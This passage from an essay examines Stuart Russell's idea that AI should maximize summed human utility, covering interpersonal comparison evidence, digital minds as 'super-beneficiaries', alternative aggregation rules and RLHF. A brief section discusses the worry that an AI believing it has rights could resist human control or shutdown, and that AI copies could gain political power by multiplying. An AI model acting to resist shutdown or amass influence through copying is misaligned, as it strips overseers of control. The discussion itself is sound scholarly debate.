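Russell also places hope in neuroscience, and his example of dopamine has some support from animal research. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, offered gambles to two monkeys and worked out from their choices how much each extra bit of reward was worth to them. The monkeys sought risk when rewards were small and avoided it when they were larger, and their dopamine responses followed the curve inferred from their choices. This is good evidence that dopamine tracks the shape of an animal's utility. But the choices had already revealed that shape, and a match within each monkey does not show whether one monkey enjoyed its reward more than the other.

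Matsumori, Iijima and colleagues (2021), a Japanese group, tried to compare how strongly different people feel. They recorded participants' brain activity during gambling tasks and found a signal in the medial frontal region that rose and fell with expected utility. For the same amount of money, the signal was larger in people with lower household incomes. The researchers also asked "impartial spectators", who had no stake in the result, to estimate how much pleasure the participants would get. These estimates agreed with the ratio between the poorer and richer groups' signals. The group then used its measurements to derive a rule for distributing goods.

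The agreement with the spectators is encouraging because it is an independent check on the brain signal. But it is little evidence of whether people's scales differ. If everyone had the same utility √x, a person with a quarter of another's wealth would gain twice as much utility from a small extra sum. The poorer group's larger signal may therefore come from having less money, even if they feel things no more intensely in general. To test Russell's guess, researchers would have to compare people in similar circumstances and see how much their signals still varied. They would also need a reason to think that equal signals mean equal feelings.

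People themselves routinely compare how strongly others feel. *Neural reward representations enable utilitarian welfare maximization* (2024), a study in the *Journal of Neuroscience*, reports that people can learn others' preferences from their choices and put them on a common scale. Those choices would be the same however strongly each person felt on such a scale, so the observer must supply the scale. The study is therefore better evidence of how we judge other people's feelings than of whether we judge them correctly.

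Some researchers doubt that even one person's brain uses a single scale of value. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* describes a rule of thumb in which a person finds the attribute on which the options differ most and chooses by that alone. Someone who followed this rule would often choose as if maximising utility, and their brain activity could correlate with value even though they never weighed the options on one scale.

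The technique is also some way from practical use. JST's *Maximizing well-being and agency on the basis of interpersonal comparison* (2023), a progress report on the Japanese programme's work up to the 2022 financial year, agrees that behaviour alone cannot support comparisons between people. The programme had chosen an approach to reading utility accurately from scans but had not yet developed the technique. It planned next to estimate utility from data that cameras can easily collect, and to use the estimates to judge transport policies for "smart cities". Cameras would be much cheaper than scanners, but they would bring back the problem of faked distress, since people can learn to look miserable.

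### Evidence from surveys

A machine could ask people how they feel, but two people who feel the same may give different answers, such as 70 and 80 out of 100. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured the size of this problem with 3,358 people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Participants rated their own lives from 0 to 100 and answered 18 calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everybody. Some of these asked about things people could see, such as how dark a circle was. If two people rate the same circle differently, the researchers attribute the difference, apart from random error, to how each person uses the scale.

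People differed in how high their answers were in general, with a standard deviation of about 8 points, and in how far apart they spread them. Benjamin and colleagues describe the spread with a stretch factor that averages 1, and they estimate that 95 per cent of people have a factor between 0.4 and 1.6. Where an average person reports a difference of 10 points, someone at the bottom of that range reports 4 and someone at the top reports 16. Nearly 90 per cent of the variation in stretch persisted when the researchers asked again, typically seven weeks later.

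If Robbie took the numbers at face value in the food example, one person with a stretch factor of 1.6 among nine average people would get 22 units. Someone with a factor of 0.4 in that person's place would get 1.7. This would happen even if all ten felt exactly the same, because stretch factors alone can make two people's answers differ by a factor of four.

Calibration questions can correct for some of this, but less well for individuals than for groups. Even with 18 questions, the typical error in one person's estimated stretch factor was 0.27, while the estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.38. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that adjusting each person's answers separately is unlikely to work. They instead correct averages and other statistics for whole groups, but Russell's machine needs each individual's scale.

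The method also assumes that people perceive the same thing alike, which Jevons doubted. Caspar Kaiser's March 2026 comments on the study list this assumption, called common perception, among its four. It is reasonable to assume that two people see the same circle as equally dark. But to calibrate reports of pain in the same way, researchers would have to assume that the same pinprick hurts everyone equally, so they could never discover that it hurts Alice more. The survey results measure how people use numbers, not how strongly they feel, so they neither support nor undermine Russell's guess that people's scales are similar.

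His best argument is still the resemblance between people's brains and reactions, which makes a thousandfold difference very unlikely. But we can't use this resemblance to tell a factor of 1 from a factor of 2 or 3, and much smaller errors matter too. In the food example, a machine that overestimated one person's scale by 20 per cent would give that person 13.8 units instead of 10.

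## Objections to the sum since 2020: artificial minds and other rules

Russell's best reason for thinking that people have similar utility scales is that they have similar brains. This reason doesn't extend to artificial minds, which engineers could build very differently. If such minds had feelings or preferences that mattered morally, some might gain far more from the same resources than any human could.

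### How a digital mind could be a utility monster

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), the philosophers Shulman and Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describe nine ways in which digital minds could become utility monsters. They think "utility monster" is a potentially offensive name for a being that may live an extraordinarily good life, so they use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources".

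Some of the nine ways concern feeling. Hunger limits how much people enjoy food, and boredom limits how much they enjoy most other things, but a designer could leave such limits out of a digital mind. More speculatively, a digital mind might feel pleasures stronger than any human's. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people evolved to feel stronger pains than pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them as much. A digital mind could be designed to feel pleasures as intense as the worst pains.

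Digital minds might also need less energy than humans. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than a human, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Up to a point, doubling its hardware would nearly double its experience, so it would avoid the diminishing returns that limit what a human gains from extra food.

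Other possibilities depend on what well-being is. If it consists of satisfied preferences, a designer could build a mind whose only desire is that there be at least fourteen stars. If it consists of goods such as knowledge and friendship, a digital mind could have more of them than any human. Shulman and Bostrom also think it would be a coincidence if minds of human size produced the most well-being for the resources they use. They find preferences of superhuman strength more problematic, because choices don't show how strong one mind's preferences are compared with another's, as with Alice and her lollipops.

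The simplest way is to make copies. In the food example, a program that gets as much utility from resources as each of the nine people does could take the monster's place and make 10,000 copies of itself. Maximizing the sum would then give all 10,009 beings equal shares, so the copies together would get 99.9 units and each person would get 0.01, the same as with a single monster whose scale was 100.

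*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse one being that outweighs a human with many beings that do so together. The two cases need different remedies. The 0–1 rule stops a single monster but not many copies, because their scales are already the same as everyone else's. The same is true of any rule that gives every being an equal share.

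Digital minds also pose a problem for people who reject utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income that covers digital minds. If the minds multiply quickly, an equal payment to everyone soon falls below what a human needs to live. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar point about voting, that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest.

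Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies of themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. Weights in a sum are harder to share this way. If each of the 10,000 copies had a weight of one ten-thousandth, the copies together would get only about 0.001 units of food, far less than one ordinary person would get.

Most experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) did not expect super-beneficiaries to matter much within ten years of the first digital mind. Their median forecast was that super-beneficiaries would account for 7.5 per cent of digital minds' welfare. The mean was 23.1 per cent and the most common answer was 0. Doubters cited the technical difficulty and the lack of a commercial reason to build one. These reasons apply less to companies making many copies of an ordinary digital mind, since software is easy to copy and each copy can do paid work.

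If super-beneficiaries existed, Shulman and Bostrom say, a simple utilitarian would have to give them everything and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. They recommend a compromise instead. Giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent would be about 99.99 per cent as good, by the sum, as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They estimate that it might also be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. That estimate depends heavily on growth, since humans would have as much as they have now only if total resources had grown 10,000-fold. In the food example, where the total is fixed, the nine people would starve.

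### Counting only humans

Russell's machine would not face this choice, at least not directly, because it counts only human preferences. Digital minds, like animals, would count only as far as humans cared about them.

One argument for leaving digital minds out is that they have no feelings to count. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, writes in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that AIs do not feel, experience or suffer. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) consider current systems unlikely to be conscious, given how engineers build them. They also think any consciousness these systems did have would be the wrong kind for personhood, because a person is a single subject whose experiences continue over time, whereas advanced AI systems increasingly resemble swarms.

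These arguments are about today's AI and would not justify ignoring a machine that felt 100 times as much as a human. Hoel and Aguirre recommend avoiding such a machine by building "qualiaphobic" networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. If developers could reliably do this, Russell's rule would wrong nobody, because there would be no digital minds for it to leave out.

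Another argument is about control. Suleyman warns that humans may be unable to control a machine that believes it has rights. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, adds that AIs with the vote would soon outnumber human voters, because people can copy them. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that rights need not prevent shutdown. They argue that under American law, even an AI with a right to continued existence could be suspended reversibly, with its state saved. This answers the worry about switching off a dangerous machine, but leaves open how much a safe one could claim while it was running.

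The sharpest attack on the compromise is AI Frontiers' essay *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), which warns that AIs could become "real-world 'utility monsters'". It compares humanity's 0.01 per cent to life in a terrarium, and predicts that utilitarians who had to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs. The attack is unfair to Shulman and Bostrom, who want to make both extremes less likely. But maximizing the sum would still favour giving humanity's share to the super-beneficiaries, since that would raise the total by about one part in 10,000.

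The essay favors Eigenism, a theory set out in *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026), under which each individual cares about others according to how closely connected they are. The blog post *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects that the theory divides a fixed amount of concern among identical copies. This division would stop a program from gaining influence by copying itself, but the post argues that it would also mean that making vast numbers of extra copies of someone who is suffering would be hardly bad at all.

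The material a digital mind is made of seems a poor reason to ignore it. Shulman and Bostrom endorse a principle under which two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or on chips. They ask whether favouring humans would resemble doctrines of racial supremacy. They allow unequal treatment where minds differ, and they think limits on copying could be fair if we would accept the same limits on humans who could copy themselves. A machine built on Russell's rule could not weigh any of this for itself, so it would consider a digital mind's suffering only if humans noticed it and cared.

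Human sympathy could also create a utility monster under a rule that counts only humans. Suppose the tenth being in the food example is a digital mind with a scale of 100, and the machine gives it no weight of its own. If each of the nine people cares about its well-being one hundredth as much as about their own, the machine counts its well-being at 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 of full weight. The digital mind then has an effective scale of 9 and gets 90 of the 100 units. People's sympathy may not grow in proportion to how much another being feels, but where it does, counting only humans does little to protect people from a utility monster.

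### Norms instead of summed preferences

Some researchers think machines should not aim at summed preferences, human or otherwise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise this aim and cite a paper that Russell wrote with Fickinger as an example of it. They do not single out his two pages on the monster, and nobody seems to have published a reply specifically to those pages.

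One of their objections is that the preferences people report may not be the ones that matter. Most users might enjoy an AI that writes copyrighted stories for them while thinking that it should not write them. Another is that comparisons between people need a moral argument. If one person's refusal to wear a mask would make someone else severely ill, we can judge that the illness matters more than the inconvenience, but we cannot derive that judgment from utility theory alone.

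They also doubt that anyone could or would build such a machine. It would have to infer everyone's preferences and plan the world's production around them, a difficulty they compare to the problems of central planning. Every developer able to build it would have reasons to favour its own investors or country. An attempt to serve everybody could leave great power with whoever made the machine.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose many AI systems, each following standards suited to its job. A self-driving car would obey the rules of the road, and an assistant would help its user but refuse to harm others. The people affected would negotiate these standards. This is a form of contractualism, the view that rules should be ones nobody affected could reasonably reject. On this view, the owners of copyrighted stories might have a veto even if most users wanted free copies.

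The nine people in the food example could object to a rule that starves them, but the monster could also object to equal shares. Each of the nine would lose about 3 units of utility in a move from equal shares to the monster's preferred division, while the monster would lose about 683 in a move back. If the person with the most to lose has the strongest objection, the monster again gets its preferred division, this time without adding anyone's losses together. To avoid this result, contractualists need some other ground for objecting, such as a right to enough food to live.

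*Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) objects to the sum with a version of Nozick's point about separate persons. Following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, it argues that whatever is good is good for someone. If Adam would enjoy something of Eve's more than she does, taking it from her and giving it to him is good for Adam and bad for Eve, and there is no third person for whom it is better overall. A utilitarian can reply, as to Nozick, that one person's loss may still matter less than another's gain.

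Russell could answer much of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say by using their own distinction between the procedure a machine follows and the standard that makes its actions right. He could let machines follow negotiated norms and still use the sum to judge whether those norms were good. Their points about computation and politics would then count against building one all-powerful planner, but not against the sum as a standard.

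Russell could also ask what happens when no existing norm covers a case. In *Human Compatible* he expects machines to find loopholes faster than societies can pass laws. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a machine could follow the norms people would have agreed to if they had bargained. But to work out those norms, the machine would have to know what people want and how much they would give up for it. Bargaining also favours those who would lose least by walking away, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that weights based on bargaining power come "perilously close" to the idea that might makes right.

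Russell has no equally good answer on comparisons between people. His guess that human scales are similar concerns what people feel, and doesn't explain why a machine should give equal feelings equal weight when one person wants a luxury and another needs medicine.

### Other ways to combine utilities

A machine could also combine people's utilities by a rule other than the sum. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) notes that most attempts to combine values in AI use some form of the sum, but describes an experiment with two alternatives: the Nash product, which multiplies people's utilities, and a Rawlsian rule, which makes the lowest utility as high as possible. All three rules did better than a model that ignored individual preferences.

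The rules give very different results in the food example. The table shows what the tenth person gets if their scale is 100, as the monster's is, or one hundredth. It includes a compromise that adds the square roots of people's utilities, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off.

| Rule | Tenth person's food, scale 100 | Tenth person's food, scale 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 99.9 | 0.001 |
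| Largest sum of square roots | 70.5 | 0.5 |
| Largest product | 10 | 10 |
| Highest minimum | 0.001 | 99.9 |

Multiplying one person's utility by 100 multiplies the product of everyone's utilities by 100 for every possible division, so the division with the largest product stays the same. The machine would not need to know anybody's scale, and nobody could gain by exaggerating theirs.

But the product depends on where each person's zero is. Suppose all ten people have a scale of 1, and one of them, Clara, also gets 10 units of utility from music, however much she eats. The product rule gives her 1 unit of food and everyone else 11. Some people will think this fair, since Clara already has more in her life. But if the machine has set her zero 10 units too low, she goes hungry because of a measurement error. The sum would give her 10 units in either case, because adding a constant to someone's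 utility doesn't change which division has the largest total. The product rule therefore avoids the problem of finding everyone's unit, but requires the machine to find everyone's zero.

Raising the lowest utility reverses the original problem. A monster with a scale of 100 gets only 0.001 units of food, because that makes it as well off as the others. Someone with a scale of 0.01 gets almost all the food but is barely better off, while the other nine fall from a utility of 3.2 to 0.1. Under this rule, people would gain by pretending to feel very little. John Rawls, after whom the rule is named, compared people's shares of goods such as income and opportunity instead of their utility. A rule that compared shares of food would give everyone 10 units.

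The rule is more attractive when the differences are small. Suppose an illness means that one person needs twice as much food as the others to get the same benefit. A machine that used the sum would give this person less food because of the illness, only 5.3 units, since food does more good elsewhere. The product gives this person 10 units, and raising the lowest utility gives 18.2.

### Votes, rankings and human feedback

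Voting would stop the monster without measuring anything, since nine people can outvote it however strongly it feels. But they can also outvote someone who needs expensive medicine, because a vote counts a mild preference the same as a desperate need. Voting also would not settle how to divide the food, because whenever anyone has some, the other nine can vote to take it and share it out.

Rankings contain more information than single votes, but they still leave out how strongly people feel. Arrow proved in his 1951 book that no rule based only on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) points out that the result depends partly on ruling out comparisons between people's preferences, a restriction that may not apply to AI systems. It adds that other impossibility theorems, about populations of different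 sizes, hold even when such comparisons are possible.

Developers of language models already use something like a ranking rule, often without choosing it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answers they prefer. The comparisons usually come from many people, but the developer pools them as if they came from one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) that this pooling is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting method in which each voter gives an option one point for every other option they rank below it.

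A Borda count can change its result when a new option appears. Suppose six people prefer answer A to B and four prefer B to A, so A wins. Then someone adds answer C, which the six rank last and the four rank between B and A. B now wins by 14 points to 12, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. In training, the result can therefore depend on which answers the developer chose to include.

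Pooled comparisons also limit how much any one person's feelings can count. Suppose nine of ten people each gain 1 unit of utility from an answer that includes a certain joke, while the tenth loses 100. The sum favours leaving the joke out, by 100 to 9. In the model of inconsistent choice used earlier, with β and everyone's scale set at 1, each of the nine picks the joke 73 per cent of the time and the tenth almost never does. The joke wins about 66 per cent of comparisons, so training favours it.

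These numbers don't show whether the tenth person is a utility monster or has a good reason to be hurt. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about the second possibility. They warn that if most of the people giving feedback do not notice that an image or phrase demeans a minority, a model trained on that feedback will almost certainly cause harm.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility such training can lose. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, which rules out utility monsters, and that people choose with consistency β. For each training method, they find the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average the trained model achieves. The best possible method has a ratio of about β/2, so if β is 20, it might achieve only a tenth of the possible average utility. Standard training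 on pooled comparisons has a ratio of at least about β. If the developer also keeps the model close to its starting point, as is usual, the ratio can grow exponentially with β or have no upper limit, depending on which answers people compare.

The loss grows with β because consistent people almost always pick the answer they prefer, whether they care a little or a lot. These results are worst cases, not measurements of real models, but they show that a developer can collect unlimited honest comparisons and still fall far short of the largest sum.

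Russell has joined the researchers who want developers to choose their rule deliberately. He co-wrote *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) with Vincent Conitzer and others. They argue that developers should draw on social choice theory when deciding whom to ask for feedback, what form it should take and how to combine conflicting answers. Their proposal does not require developers to use the sum, which Russell was still defending that year in his exchange with Gardels.
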